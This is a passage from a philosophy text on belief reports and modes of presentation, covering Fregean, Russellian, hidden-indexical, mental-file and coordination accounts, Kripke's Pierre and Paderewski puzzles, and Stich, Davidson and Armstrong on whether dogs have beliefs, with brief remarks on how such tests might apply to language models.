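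Some Fregeans reply that the rule was only meant for sentences in which all occurrences of any given expression are under the same number of verbs like "knows". They call a pattern "weakly valid" if all its instances of this restricted kind are valid. Goodman and Lederman object that this standard is too weak, because even the absurd pattern "if someone knows that P, then not P" meets it. P always occurs once after "knows" and once outside it, so the pattern has no instances of the restricted kind and therefore no invalid ones.

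They don't offer this as a refutation of Frege. A Fregean can still say that Hammurabi believes one thing and not the other, and can keep a restricted rule of substitution. But the theory no longer has the advantage Kaplan saw in it, of explaining the reports without changing classical logic.

### A hidden reference to a mode

In the hidden-indexical theory, which Schiffer formulated and Mark Crimmins and John Perry developed, names keep their ordinary reference after "believes". The mode enters as a third thing that the report is about:

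Believes (Hammurabi, ⟨Venus, being visible in the evening⟩, *m*)

The angle brackets enclose a singular proposition, made up of the planet itself and a property. The letter *m* stands for the mode under which Hammurabi believes it. The reference to the mode is "hidden" because no word in the report stands for it, and "indexical" because it depends on context, as the reference of "here" does. The proposition is the same whether we say "Hesperus" or "Phosphorus", but the report is true with "Hesperus", when we normally mean Hammurabi's evening mode, and false with "Phosphorus", when we normally mean his morning mode.

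A speaker usually has no access to the particular mode in somebody else's mind. Schiffer therefore lets the report specify only a *type* of mode. In the version that Mărășoiu, in *Does the Hidden Indexical Theory of Belief Reports Have a Logical Form*, discusses, the report about Hammurabi means roughly:

∃*m* (*m* is of type Φ, and Hammurabi believes the proposition under *m*)

The context supplies the type Φ, which might be the type of modes that present Venus as an evening star.

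Schiffer himself raised a serious objection, the logical-form problem. In English, "believes" seems to relate two things, a believer and what they believe, which leaves no clear place for a mode. Mărășoiu finds several complaints under this heading. One is that the theory gives the verb the wrong number of places. Another is that English speakers would have to be mistaken about a verb they all know how to use. A third is a dilemma about the silent phrase "under mode *m*". If the verb requires the phrase, ordinary belief reports are incomplete sentences. If the phrase is optional, like "on Tuesday", it is odd that we can't work out whether the report is true without it. The last is that modes are too obscure to include in the meaning of a sentence.

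Richard Larson and Peter Ludlow offer a semantic solution, in which the believer is related to a structure containing both the words of the that-clause and the things they refer to. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" then give different structures, and "believes" needs only two places, one for the believer and one for the structure. Katarzyna Jaszczolt offers a pragmatic solution, in which hearers add a mode when they interpret the report in context. Mărășoiu prefers this solution, partly because it explains when and why modes enter the interpretation. On this solution, the mode a report conveys depends largely on the speaker and the hearer, so we can't simply infer the believer's mode from the sentence.

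### Names that contribute only their bearers

Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames hold the naive Russellian view, on which the Phosphorus report is true. On this view, both reports attribute to Hammurabi a belief in the same singular proposition about Venus, which he does believe. The view therefore keeps the classical rule of substitution.

Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, still needs something like modes, which he calls ways of taking a proposition; others call them guises. He introduces a three-place relation, BEL, which holds when a thinker is disposed to agree inwardly with a proposition taken in a certain way. Ordinary belief is then:

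A believes *p* if and only if ∃*x* (A takes *p* in way *x*, and BEL(A, *p*, *x*))

One way is enough. Hammurabi agrees with the proposition when he takes it in the evening way, so he believes it. But he also *withholds* belief from it:

∃*x* (A takes *p* in way *x*, and not BEL(A, *p*, *x*))

Salmon took the idea for this second formula from Kaplan's treatment of suspended judgement, where the position of "not" mattered in the same way. Belief and withheld belief are compatible, so a full description of Hammurabi has to mention both of his ways of taking the proposition, even though the ordinary report mentions neither.

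According to Salmon, the Phosphorus report seems false because it suggests that Hammurabi would accept the sentence "Phosphorus is visible in the evening", although this is not part of what the report means. Similarly, "Some students passed" suggests that not all of them did, but it is true if they all did. Soames appeals instead to what a speaker asserts, which can be true when the proposition the sentence expresses is false, or false when that proposition is true. Sider and Braun agree that his view seems to fit people's intuitions, but they argue that it faces old objections to treating names as disguised descriptions.

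Jennifer Saul defends the view by pointing out that we also resist substituting names in sentences that aren't about anyone's beliefs. "Clark Kent went into the phone booth and Superman came out" seems true, but no longer does if we replace one name with the other. She concludes that such intuitions are unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a sentence by the historian Orlando Figes, who wrote that Shostakovich always signalled his connections to the traditions of St Petersburg "even if he was forced to live in Leningrad". Figes knew these were the same city and relied on his readers to know it. The example is evidence against Saul's suggestion that we are just confused. It also shows that a speaker can have good reasons for preferring one name even when nobody mistakes one object for two. An observer's choice of "Pelé" over "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" therefore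 isn't by itself evidence about how a model thinks of him.

Explaining what people do is a harder problem. Suppose Lex Luthor believes that he should hide if Superman is nearby. He sees Clark Kent and doesn't hide. On Salmon's view, Lex believes that Superman is nearby, so he seems to have missed an elementary inference. David Braun replies that rationality requires the inference only if Lex takes the proposition that Superman is nearby in matching ways when he believes it and when he believes the conditional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as a little ad hoc. If Braun is right, predicting whether Lex will hide also requires knowing how he takes the proposition, not just which propositions he believes.

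### Mental files

Salmon and Schiffer mostly describe what modes do and leave open what they are. One answer is the theory of mental files, which goes back to Paul Grice in 1969 and which Recanati has developed at length. We keep information in separate files, each for what we take to be one object. Hammurabi has two files on Venus, one containing "visible in the evening" and the other containing "visible before dawn". If he learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus, he could merge the files or link them, so that whatever he later learned about either star would be available for both.

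Two files can have the same contents. Somebody who knows only that Feynman and Gell-Mann were leading physicists can keep a file on each, with "leading physicist" in both. A file can also contain errors and still be about its object. According to an idea from Gareth Evans, a file is about the dominant causal source of its information. Critics ask why we need the file if the causal source already determines what the thinker is referring to. This is a fair objection to files as a theory of reference, but not to using them to explain why Hammurabi doesn't combine his information.

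Openshaw points out in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* that Recanati treats files as vehicles of thought that play the role of modes of presentation. A file is then part of the thinker's mental organisation rather than part of what the thinker believes. Someone who agrees with Salmon about belief reports can therefore accept files, and Braun and Saul use them to explain why the phone booth sentence seems true. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have extended the idea to AI systems.

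### Coordination

Kit Fine thinks we can do without a separate sense for each name, because the relation between uses of names is what matters. In "Hesperus is Hesperus" the two uses are coordinated, meaning that the sentence presents its object *as the same* each time. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" *states* that the objects are the same, and somebody can understand it while disagreeing. Fine's test for coordination is whether a person who understands what was said could sensibly ask if it concerns one object. If a friend says "Cicero was an orator" and later "Cicero was honest", using the name in the same way, a listener who asks whether that was the same Cicero hasn't understood.

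The difference appears in reasoning, as John Campbell showed. Compare two inferences:

1. Hesperus is bright. Hesperus is visible in the evening. So something is both bright and visible in the evening.
2. Hesperus is visible in the evening. Phosphorus is visible before dawn. So something is visible both in the evening and before dawn.

Since both names stand for Venus, neither inference can lead from truth to falsehood. Hammurabi can draw the one about brightness as it stands, but for the other he would need the extra premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus. In Campbell's phrase, he can "trade upon" the identity only when he uses a single name in a single way.

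Fine's account explains Hammurabi's ignorance by a lack of coordination between his uses of the two names. To explain why the Phosphorus report sounds false, the account would also have to connect the reporter's word with one of Hammurabi's. Krista Lawlor objects that coordination, as Fine understands it, requires the names to refer. But someone who believes in a non-existent planet can also coordinate thoughts about it, in the ordinary sense of treating them as about one thing. Paolo Bonardi argues that coordination belongs to the thinker and not to the meaning of the words, since people who have no doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus seem to coordinate the two names.

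### Pierre and Paderewski

Kripke argues that puzzles about belief may not come from substituting one name for another name of the same thing. His own puzzles rely on the disquotation principle, by which we infer what people believe from the sentences they sincerely accept. These sentences can't contain words like "I", because your assent to "I am hungry" doesn't show that you believe that *I* am hungry. A stronger version of the principle adds that speakers who are not reticent will accept sentences that express what they believe. Kripke also assumes that a true sentence stays true when translated into another language.

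Pierre grows up in France, speaking only French, and from what he hears of a famous city called "Londres" he concludes "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from the people around him, without translating from French. He never realises that the city he lives in is Londres. Sider, in *Kripke's puzzle about belief*, sets out the paradox in steps like these:

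1. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, and translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre assents to "London is not pretty" and doesn't assent to "London is pretty".
4. By the stronger disquotation principle, Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other. The argument closely resembles the usual case against Salmon's view, in which someone assents to a sentence containing "Hesperus" but not to the same sentence with "Phosphorus" in its place. But neither step involves substituting one name for another. If the principles behind our belief reports produce a contradiction by themselves, we should be wary of using them to show that substitution fails. The problem also arises for desire. In *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, McGinn imagines Pierre reading a French book mostly about Kensington and an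 English one mostly about Hackney, and forming both a desire to visit London and a desire not to.

Kripke's other case uses one language and one name. Peter goes to a recital by a pianist called Paderewski and concludes that Paderewski has musical talent. Later he sees the Polish prime minister, also called Paderewski. Peter thinks politicians have no musical talent, so he concludes that this Paderewski has none. The pianist and the prime minister are the same man, Ignacy Jan Paderewski. Kripke asks whether Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent, and offers no answer.

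The rival accounts each have a reply. A Fregean says "Paderewski" has two senses for Peter, and we should make clear whether we mean Paderewski the pianist or Paderewski the statesman. A hidden-indexical theorist can let context settle which one we mean, for example if we have been discussing Peter's opinions of various pianists. On the file theory, Peter has two files with the same label. Fine allows us to report either belief separately but not to join the reports with "and", because we would then be coordinating two uses of the name that Peter doesn't coordinate.

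Salmon says that Peter believes the proposition and also believes its denial. To explain why this isn't irrational, he replaces the rule that a rational person never believes both with a weaker one:

Not (BEL(A, *p*, *x*) and BEL(A, not-*p*, Neg(*x*)))

Here Neg(*x*) is the way of taking the denial of *p* that corresponds to taking *p* in way *x*. Peter obeys this rule because he affirms Paderewski's talent in one way and denies it in another. Salmon extends the Pierre case to include a third attitude. If Pierre also learns Italian and takes "Londra" to name a third city, about which he has no opinion, he believes, disbelieves and suspends judgement on the same proposition. Salmon insists that these cases would require ways of taking propositions even if Frege were right about names. So the two sides disagree about what belief reports mean, but both accept that Peter thinks of Paderewski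 in two ways.

The Paderewski case also shows that we can't count modes by counting names. A language model might use one body of information for the name "Paderewski" in a passage about concerts and another in a passage about Polish politics. A researcher who only swapped names would miss this difference. Finding it would require keeping the name and changing the text around it.

### What fixes a mode

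Without further context, "Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent" may not settle which of Peter's beliefs the speaker means. The report is then indeterminate, but Peter still has two clearly separate ways of thinking of Paderewski, whatever anyone says about him. A mode of presentation is determinate if facts about the believer fix it, so that the attributor's words can describe it correctly or incorrectly but can't create it.

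These facts must fix which names, descriptions and experiences the believer treats as being about the same object. They need not single out a description, since someone who knows Feynman and Gell-Mann only as leading physicists has two determinate modes of presentation but no description that separates them.

*Inference.* Peter will infer "there is a talented Pole" directly from "the pianist is Polish" and "the pianist is talented". He won't combine what he knows about the pianist with what he knows about the prime minister unless somebody tells him they are the same man. A believer who regularly combines two pieces of information without relying on an identity premise treats them as being about one thing.

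We can find the boundaries of a mode of presentation by seeing which expectations change when the believer learns something new. If Peter hears that the pianist has broken his wrist, he will expect cancelled concerts, but he won't expect the prime minister to appear in a sling.

Peter would be surprised to learn that the pianist is the prime minister, but not that the pianist is the pianist. By the modal version of Frege's constraint, if an identity claim could inform a rational believer, its two sides correspond to different modes of presentation.

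These tests give the same result for Peter, but they can give different results in other cases. A modern astronomer who reads that Hesperus has an atmosphere immediately applies this to Phosphorus, which suggests a single mode. But the astronomer can still imagine having been wrong that Hesperus is Phosphorus, which suggests two. We might describe this as one file with two labels or as two files with a permanent link. If the astronomer would reason the same way on both descriptions, we can't use that reasoning to decide which is right.

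A single failure proves little. Peter might miss an inference because he is tired, and a language model that chooses its words partly at random might give two different answers to exactly the same question. Evidence for two modes has to be a pattern in which the believer reliably combines information within each of two groups but fails to combine it between them.

In some cases the facts determine only a range of acceptable modes of presentation. Suppose a dog runs to the door when it hears its owner's step. One observer says it believes its owner is home, and another says it believes the person who feeds it is home. The dog's behaviour probably rules out its thinking of him as the treasurer of the local chess club. To choose between the remaining reports, we could have somebody else feed the dog for a month and see whose step brings it to the door. If the dog would respond consistently,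 its mode of presentation was more specific than we knew. If its response would depend on irrelevant details, such as the time of day, there may be nothing more specific to find, and both reports are acceptable.

A model's mode of presentation could be indeterminate in a similar way. The model might apply what it has learned about "Pelé" to "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" when the question concerns football, but not when it concerns his family, and small changes of wording might reverse this. Some of its answers would then fit with its having one mode, and others with its having two. The model that answers questions about Pelé equally well when they use his short name, his nickname or his shirt number, but not when they use his full name, is a different case. On a theory that identifies modes with descriptions, its mode is indeterminate. On the file theory, its mode could be determinate, because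 all three expressions would lead to the same file.

### What a non-human believer would need

In the descriptive form of Frege's theory, a believer must have information that picks out one object and determines what the believer is thinking about. Kripke's examples suggest that many people lack such information for many of the names they use, so it would be unfair to require it of a model. In Chalmers's version, the believer needs less information but must have acquired the name from others and somehow use it as they do.

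Defenders of the hidden-indexical theory differ on what counts as a mode of presentation. For Schiffer, anything that plays the role of a mode is one, so a system with the right pattern of responses could have modes whatever happened inside it. Crimmins and Perry take modes to be particular structures in the believer's mind, so we would need to find corresponding structures in the system. On both views, a speaker who ascribes a belief to the system must refer to a type of mode that the system has. Someone who says that a model believes something of Pelé "as the King" might refer to a type that corresponds to nothing in the model.

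Salmon's account makes it easy to attribute beliefs to a system once it can grasp propositions. If the system is disposed to agree with a proposition when taking it in even one way, it believes that proposition, and we can report the belief using any name for the object. But Salmon means inward agreement, so producing the word "yes" would not be enough unless it expressed such a disposition.

The file theory is the most specific about internal organisation. Information about an object must be stored or linked so that the system uses it together, and it should be possible to alter one file without directly altering another. This organisation could be spread across a network, so there need not be a literal record labelled "Pelé". But a system that answered every question about Pelé correctly, each by a separate route with nothing connecting the answers, would have no file on him.

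Fine's account requires a relation between uses of a name rather than an object. A system would have to treat certain uses as being about the same thing, and reason accordingly without an extra premise that they are. Repeating the same string is not enough, because "Michael Jordan" might refer to the basketball player in one sentence and the computer scientist in the next. If a model is told that Michael Jordan won six championships and that Michael Jordan wrote a paper on variational inference, it should not conclude that one man did both.

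## Stich's objections to attributing beliefs by the transparent reading

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), the philosopher Stephen Stich used the example of a dog called Fido to show how hard it is to say exactly what Fido believes. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes outside and paws at the spot. We would naturally say that he believes there is a meaty bone in the yard and wants to get it.

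Fido doesn't seem to have the concept of a bone. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear, but a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein might fool him, and nobody could explain the mistake to him. If a person were as ignorant about bones, we would hesitate to credit them with any belief about a bone. The same difficulty arises for "meat", "yard" and "bury".

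But there is also a strong case for saying that Fido has beliefs. We explain what people do with a rough theory in which perception produces beliefs, beliefs lead to further beliefs, and beliefs and desires together produce action. For example, a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and so believes it is there. When salty potato chips make him thirsty, he wants a beer and goes to get one. We can explain a dog's behaviour in the same way, with different foods. Fido may also infer that scratching at the door will get him the bone, because scratching brings his master and his master opens the door. Since humans and dogs are so similar in behaviour and ancestry, it would be surprising if the theory were true of humans and not of dogs.

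So Fido apparently believes something, but we can't say what. Stich argues that we can't solve this problem by reading the report about Fido transparently, with "bone" indicating what his belief is about but not how he thinks of it.

### Davidson's test

Donald Davidson denied that animals have beliefs. One of his arguments, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* calls the intensionality test, relies on the fine distinctions that opaque reports draw. Suppose Fido chases a cat up a tree and barks at the bottom. He might believe that the cat is in the tree, that a small furry thing is up there, or that something furry has climbed the tallest object in the yard. We could ask a person which of these they believed, but Davidson thought that nothing in the behaviour of a creature without speech could justify choosing one report over the others.

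Some critics took Davidson to mean that if we can't verify what a dog thinks, it doesn't think. They objected that being unable to verify a thought doesn't show that it is absent. Davidson denied relying on any such principle, and meant the test only to undermine our confidence in opaque reports about animals.

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a bolder argument elsewhere in Davidson's work. There, Davidson argues that a creature without language has no beliefs, because beliefs have definite content and only what we express in language has definite content. Roskies replies that Davidson never justifies the word "only", since beliefs and sentences may both have definite content without beliefs depending on sentences. She also questions whether all human beliefs have definite content.

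### Armstrong's answer

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had proposed a way to talk about a dog's beliefs without choosing between such descriptions. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he held that our reports of animal beliefs are transparent. When we say that a dog believes his master is at the door, we attribute to the dog a belief of the form R(a, b), where:

- *a* is the dog's own concept of an individual, which picks out the person we call his master;
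- *b* is the dog's own concept of the thing we call the door;
- R is the dog's own concept of a relation, which applies to the same pairs of things as our word "at", or nearly the same.

The report identifies what the dog's concepts apply to, but not the concepts themselves. Armstrong thought that only an opaque report could give the actual content of the belief, and that animal psychologists might need generations of work before anyone could make one. Until then we could go on saying that the dog believes his master is at the door, much as we can say that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy without mentioning the brown hat.

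Davidson didn't think that transparent reports avoided the problem. According to a summary of his paper "Rational Animals" on the blog Notes from the Wired, he argued that even the report that the dog thinks, with respect to the oak tree, that the cat went up it assumes that the dog can single out the tree in thought. Davidson held that nobody can have a belief about a thing without a great many true beliefs about things of that kind. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a dog with a belief about a cat would need many beliefs such as that cats are animals, that they last through changes and that they can move around, though no particular one is required. Without such beliefs, we would have no grounds for saying that the dog's belief was about a cat rather than the surface of a cat or a brief stage in the cat's history. This view, that what a belief is about depends on its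 place in a network of other beliefs, is a form of *holism*.

### The chairman and the panda

Stich begins with a point about English. Armstrong's proposal needs more than the exchange of co-referring terms that the transparent reading allows. It also requires us to swap predicates, the parts of the sentence that say what the object is like. It treats this pattern as valid:

1. S believes that *a* is P.
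2. All and only the things that are P are Q.
3. Therefore, S believes that *a* is Q.

Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to sit in on his class. By coincidence, the people who are going to sit in on it are exactly the people who have witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity. Armstrong's transparent reading would let us conclude that Jones believes the chairman has witnessed such a birth. Stich says that no reading of the English sentence permits this inference. If he is right, our everyday reports about dogs can't mean what Armstrong takes them to mean.

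This claim about English is less secure than it looked in 1979. Suppose Anna wants a certain make of green raincoat, and Bill, whom she has never met, owns one. Many speakers would accept "Anna wants a raincoat like Bill's", although she doesn't think of what she wants in that way. Tancredi and Sharvit's analysis of belief reports may even permit the inference about the panda, since "whoever is going to audit the class has witnessed the birth of a panda" seems to be the kind of premise they let an assessor add. If it does, either the report about the panda has a true reading that is very hard to hear, or their rule is too permissive.

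Little depends on this, because Stich himself calls the objection superficial. Armstrong could admit that English has no suitable verb and invent one. Stich writes it "believes*" and gives it this truth condition:

S believes* that R(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if there are terms a₁′, …, aₙ′ that denote the same things as a₁, …, aₙ, and a predicate R′ that applies to exactly or nearly the same things as R, such that "S believes that R′(a₁′, …, aₙ′)" is true on the opaque reading.

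With this verb we can say that Fido believes* there is a bone in the yard without the word "bone" committing us to anything about his concepts. But like Kaplan's formula for Ralph and Ortcutt, the definition makes the transparent report true only if some opaque report is true. Armstrong accepted this consequence because he thought that such a report existed and that we just didn't know it. Stich's main objection is that ignorance doesn't explain why we can't give the opaque report.

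### What a perfect study of the dog would find

Imagine that psychologists spend years finding out which objects Fido treats as bones. They produce a list of properties of shape, surface, hardness, colour and chemistry, P₁ to Pₙ, and he responds to an object as a bone when and only when it has all of them. Now someone puts such a bone in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. We might try either of these opaque reports:

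- Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him.
- Fido believes that there is an object in front of him that is P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ.

The report that mentions a bone faces the earlier difficulty about Fido's concepts. The report with the list is even worse, because we would attribute that belief only to someone who knew a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry. The psychologists have learned exactly what Fido's concept applies to, but they still can't say what he believes.

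Stich's explanation is that we are comfortable saying someone believes a specific thing only if we can assume they have a broad network of related beliefs much like our own. When someone shares few of our beliefs on a subject, we start to say that they lack our concepts. Learning more about Fido won't let us say specifically what he believes, because he will still have no beliefs about skeletons or butchers.

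Davidson had made a similar point about the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool bodies that circle a very large, hot star. Davidson asked whether we can be certain that the ancients were thinking about the earth if they believed none of this. He concluded that a believer needs a background of *true* beliefs, whereas Stich requires a background that the believer *shares* with us. For Stich, somebody who has no false beliefs about the earth but lacks nearly all of ours would be just as hard to describe as somebody who was wrong about everything.

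This argument doesn't show that the truth condition for "believes*" is unmet, because the condition requires only that a suitable predicate exist, not that English speakers already have one. Perhaps we could learn or invent a predicate that expresses Fido's concept. Stich would presumably reply that a new word gets its meaning for us from our own network of beliefs, which still wouldn't be like Fido's.

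### Beliefs that nobody can put into words

Stich argues that our ordinary notion of belief combines two features. A belief has a functional role, meaning that it interacts with perception, desires, other beliefs and behaviour in certain ways. It also has content that we can express in a sentence after "believes that". The two features go together in people who live as we do, so we rarely notice that there are two. Fido has states that play the right functional role but have no content we can express, so Stich doesn't conclude that Fido has no beliefs. He says that other "organisms or automata" could also have such states, if their beliefs formed a network very different from ours.

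If we call these states beliefs, we have to accept beliefs that nobody can report in the usual way. It is also unclear when they are true, because we have no sentence that states their truth conditions. This makes it hard to call Fido rational, since good reasoning largely consists of moving from truths to further truths.

Refusing to call these states beliefs also causes problems. Some distant ancestors or future scientists may think so differently from us that we couldn't express their thoughts in our sentences, but it would be perverse to say that such a scientist had no beliefs when she explained the accepted theory of her day. Whether a state counted as a belief would also depend on how closely its owner resembled us, and that distinction is of no use in a science of behaviour.

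Stich concluded in 1979 that our concept of belief doesn't settle whether animals have beliefs. Adapting a remark by his young son, he wrote, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He suspected that scientific psychology, if it kept the concept at all, would soon strip it of content.

### Belief reports as claims of similarity

Four years later, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of a book on folk psychology, Stich (1983) offered a theory of belief reports that led him to revise this verdict. He holds that "believes" has one meaning rather than separate transparent and opaque senses, and that context accounts for the differences between reports.

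On this theory, someone who reports a belief gives a small performance. Compare "The sergeant chewed out the recruit and then went like *that*", which the speaker completes with a gesture. In "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury", the words after "that" are the gesture. The speaker utters them without asserting them, to exhibit what a certain belief would typically lead a person to say. "S believes that *p*" then means roughly:

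*p*. S is in a belief state similar to the one that would typically have caused me to say *that*, if I had said it in earnest.

Stich once looked for a strict relation of sameness of content to replace "similar", but came to think that no such relation exists. One of his examples is Mrs T, who gradually lost her memory. Before her illness, she clearly believed that McKinley was assassinated. Late in the illness, when she had lost nearly every related belief, she clearly didn't believe it. It would be arbitrary to name a day on which she stopped, because her state became less like ours gradually.

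Two belief states can be similar in three main respects:

- In *causal pattern*, if they interact in similar ways with perception, other mental states and behaviour. Stich considers this the basic respect, because we look at the others only when two states already resemble each other somewhat in causal pattern.
- In *ideology*, if similar networks of other beliefs surround them. We can judge this separately for each concept in a belief, so two people may match in what they think about the bourgeoisie but not in what they think about abstract art.
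- In *reference*, if the words that the believers would use to express them refer to the same things. Reference may depend on the history of a word or on how other people use it, and Stich had already argued in 1978, with the example of an exact replica of a person, that it can vary without any difference in behaviour.

Context determines how much each respect matters. Suppose Mrs T, late in her illness, sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. A researcher tells her she can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. It now seems natural to say she believes he was assassinated, because we are interested in what she does rather than how much history she remembers. Similarly, a quiz producer may say that little Alice shouldn't be asked about E = mc² for the grand prize because she knows it.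 We would hesitate to say she knows it if she had to use the equation to solve a problem.

Stich treats swapping names in the same way. Tom has heard of Dwight Eisenhower only as "Ike". Normally we can say that Tom believes Eisenhower was a politician, because his belief is very similar to ours and is about the same man. But the same report sounds wrong in a story in which Tom loses a quiz because he can't answer a question about "Eisenhower". Other philosophers would say that the report is true on the transparent reading and false on the opaque one. Stich says the quiz only makes Tom's response to the word "Eisenhower" important.

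The respects can also conflict. A dying spy recognises his attacker, Boris A. Nogoodnik, and whispers "Boris Nogoodnik did it" to Edgar, an FBI agent who has never heard the name before. Edgar follows clues that the killer planted to incriminate another man, Boris B. Nogoodnik, and comes to believe that the killer lives on Front Street and drives a Fiat, as Boris B. does. Edgar got the name through a chain that leads back to Boris A., but Stich thinks Edgar clearly believes that Boris B. did it. Here the mass of information associated with the name outweighs where the name came from.

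When Fido chases a squirrel and then barks at the foot of an oak, we can ordinarily say truly that he believes the squirrel is up the tree. If a sceptic then asks whether Fido knows that squirrels are animals, or could tell one from a squirrel-shaped machine, the differences between him and us become important, and the same sentence can be false. Stich therefore no longer calls the question of animal belief moot, because some ordinary reports about animals are true in the conversations where they are made.

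### Is the transparent reading only a matter of context?

Stich considers the objection that similarity is too vague a notion to explain opaque reports, in which changing a single word can make a true report false. He replies that a visitor to a gallery may call two portraits very similar although only one of the sitters wears earrings, but an expert comparing an original with a forgery wouldn't call them very similar if the forger had left out the earrings. Likewise, when a conversation is about exactly what a person would say, a small change of wording can matter a great deal.

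Jaszczolt (1995), in *Expressions of Belief and Belief Ascription*, defends the distinction that Stich rejects. She agrees with him that "believes" isn't ambiguous as a word and that belief reports don't have two grammatical structures, but she objects that he assumes there are no other kinds of ambiguity. In her view, belief reports are ambiguous in how the names in them refer, and this ambiguity is too systematic to explain by context.

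She also thinks that the transparent reading is the default. If Tom says that he thinks Frege is still alive, we take him to mean Frege without stopping to wonder whom he means by the name. We begin to ask how he thinks of Frege only if he then points to a passer-by and calls him the author of Frege's best-known essay. A reporter can therefore assume the transparent reading until there is reason to doubt it, and needn't know whether the believer would accept the reporter's words.

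In Zhang and Davidson's experiments, Julie's mistake about who wrote the poem made readers less willing to accept a transparent report. Both views can explain this result. Jaszczolt could say that the mistake gives readers a reason for doubt, which makes them abandon the transparent reading. Stich could say that it makes the difference between Julie's belief and ours more important. Separating the two explanations would require a context in which they lead to different predictions, and neither account is precise enough to make one easy to find.

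Stich admits that he can't say in detail how context determines the weight of each respect of similarity, and this is a serious weakness in his account. If a report sounds true, we can always say that the context emphasised a respect in which the two states are similar, and if it sounds false, that it emphasised one in which they differ. The examples of Mrs T and Tom are still persuasive, because we can see what the change of context does in each. But for a new kind of believer, we can't use the account to work out in advance which reports to accept.

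### Giving the dog's concept a name

Several philosophers have answered Davidson, and by implication Stich, by proposing that we make up words for what animals think. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, and separately José Bermúdez, hold that we can study which things an animal tells apart and then stipulate the meanings of the terms in our reports, so that the reports attribute no more than the evidence supports. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez adds a theory of content for such reports, on which true beliefs are those that cause a thinker to act in ways that satisfy its desires. Jerry Fodor has criticised this theory.

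*A Content Theory of Belief* discusses a word of this kind, "furrel", which applies to everything, living or mechanical, that Fido treats exactly as he treats squirrels. When he chases a squirrel-shaped machine up a tree, we could say that he mistakenly believes there is a squirrel in the tree, or that he correctly believes there is a furrel in it. Stich sees nothing in our everyday practice that favours either report. The choice determines whether Fido has made a mistake, and a theory of what he believes ought to settle that.

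Bermúdez's theory might settle it. If Fido wants something to eat, a belief that leads him to chase a machine won't get him food, so we have some reason to count the belief as false. That would favour "squirrel", or at least "edible furrel". If he only wants something to chase, the machine satisfies that desire. So we would need to know what he wants before we could say what he believes, and a dog's desires are no easier to put into words than its beliefs.

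Still, stipulated terms are more useful than Stich's original argument suggests. A researcher who says that Fido believes there is a furrel in the tree, and explains how Fido responds to furrels, has told us a lot about what Fido will do. Stich allows something similar for people whose ideas are very unlike ours: an anthropologist can describe their beliefs using the people's own words and explain at length how those beliefs relate to one another and to what people do. But a new word doesn't let us report a belief without the explanation, as "bone" does when we talk about a neighbour's beliefs.

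### Would people pass the same test?

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reconstruct the case against animal belief as an argument from two premises:

1. We are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in ascribing specific beliefs to them.
2. We are not justified in ascribing specific beliefs to animals.
3. Therefore, we are not justified in ascribing beliefs to animals.

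They reject both premises. They argue that the claim about specific beliefs relies on a standard that people don't meet either. No two people have identical networks of belief, and our beliefs differ greatly from those of people who lived 2,000 years ago, but we still explain what those people did by what they believed. Our own beliefs often guide us without our having put them into words, and when we do, the words may fit only roughly. If we accept approximate reports of what people believe, we should also accept them for dogs.

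They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says that he thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Her report explains his tears, although he doesn't know his teacher's name. But the example doesn't answer the objection about Fido's bone. The mother replaces only Davy's way of thinking of his teacher, using a name instead, which nearly everyone allows. Davy apparently shares her concept of being too strict, but we have no word for what Fido takes the object to be.

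The charge that Stich's standard is too strict is also only partly fair. He required two networks to be largely alike, not identical, as Starzak and Newen acknowledge in a note. Their remaining complaint is that he assumes we know how much likeness is enough. But by 1983, he had stopped looking for a fixed amount and held that it depends on context. Starzak and Newen end up with a similar view. They say that when we hear that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we understand the report relative to what three-year-olds can do. Nobody takes it to mean that the child could define "uncle".

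Against the other premise, they argue that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what they are. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they detect oleic acid. A piping plover can learn which people threaten its nest, but it has only one response to those that do, which is to pretend that its wing is broken. Beliefs aren't tied to a single response in this way. Rats in a maze with eight arms can learn that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means chocolate in arm 7 at midday, and they can quickly adjust when the arrangement changes. Starzak and Newen therefore look for three things:

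- complex behaviour that the animal can adapt to new situations;
- internal states that mainly carry information and that can combine with one another and with various desires;
- a capacity to take in new evidence, sort it and revise those states accordingly.

Each of these comes in degrees, so a state can be more or less like a belief. Stich would have little reason to object. He too argued, in 1979, that a state could have the functional role of a belief without having content that we can express. He doubted that our ordinary concept of belief establishes that such a state is a belief, and Starzak and Newen in effect recommend that we call it one.

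### How much agreement is enough?

Another reply is to reject holism itself. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that if the content of a belief depends on all or nearly all of the believer's other beliefs, then no two people believe the same thing, since they always differ about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a chief weakness of Davidson's argument. If a dog can't have beliefs about cats because it doesn't know enough about them, we need to explain why a child or a city dweller knows enough.

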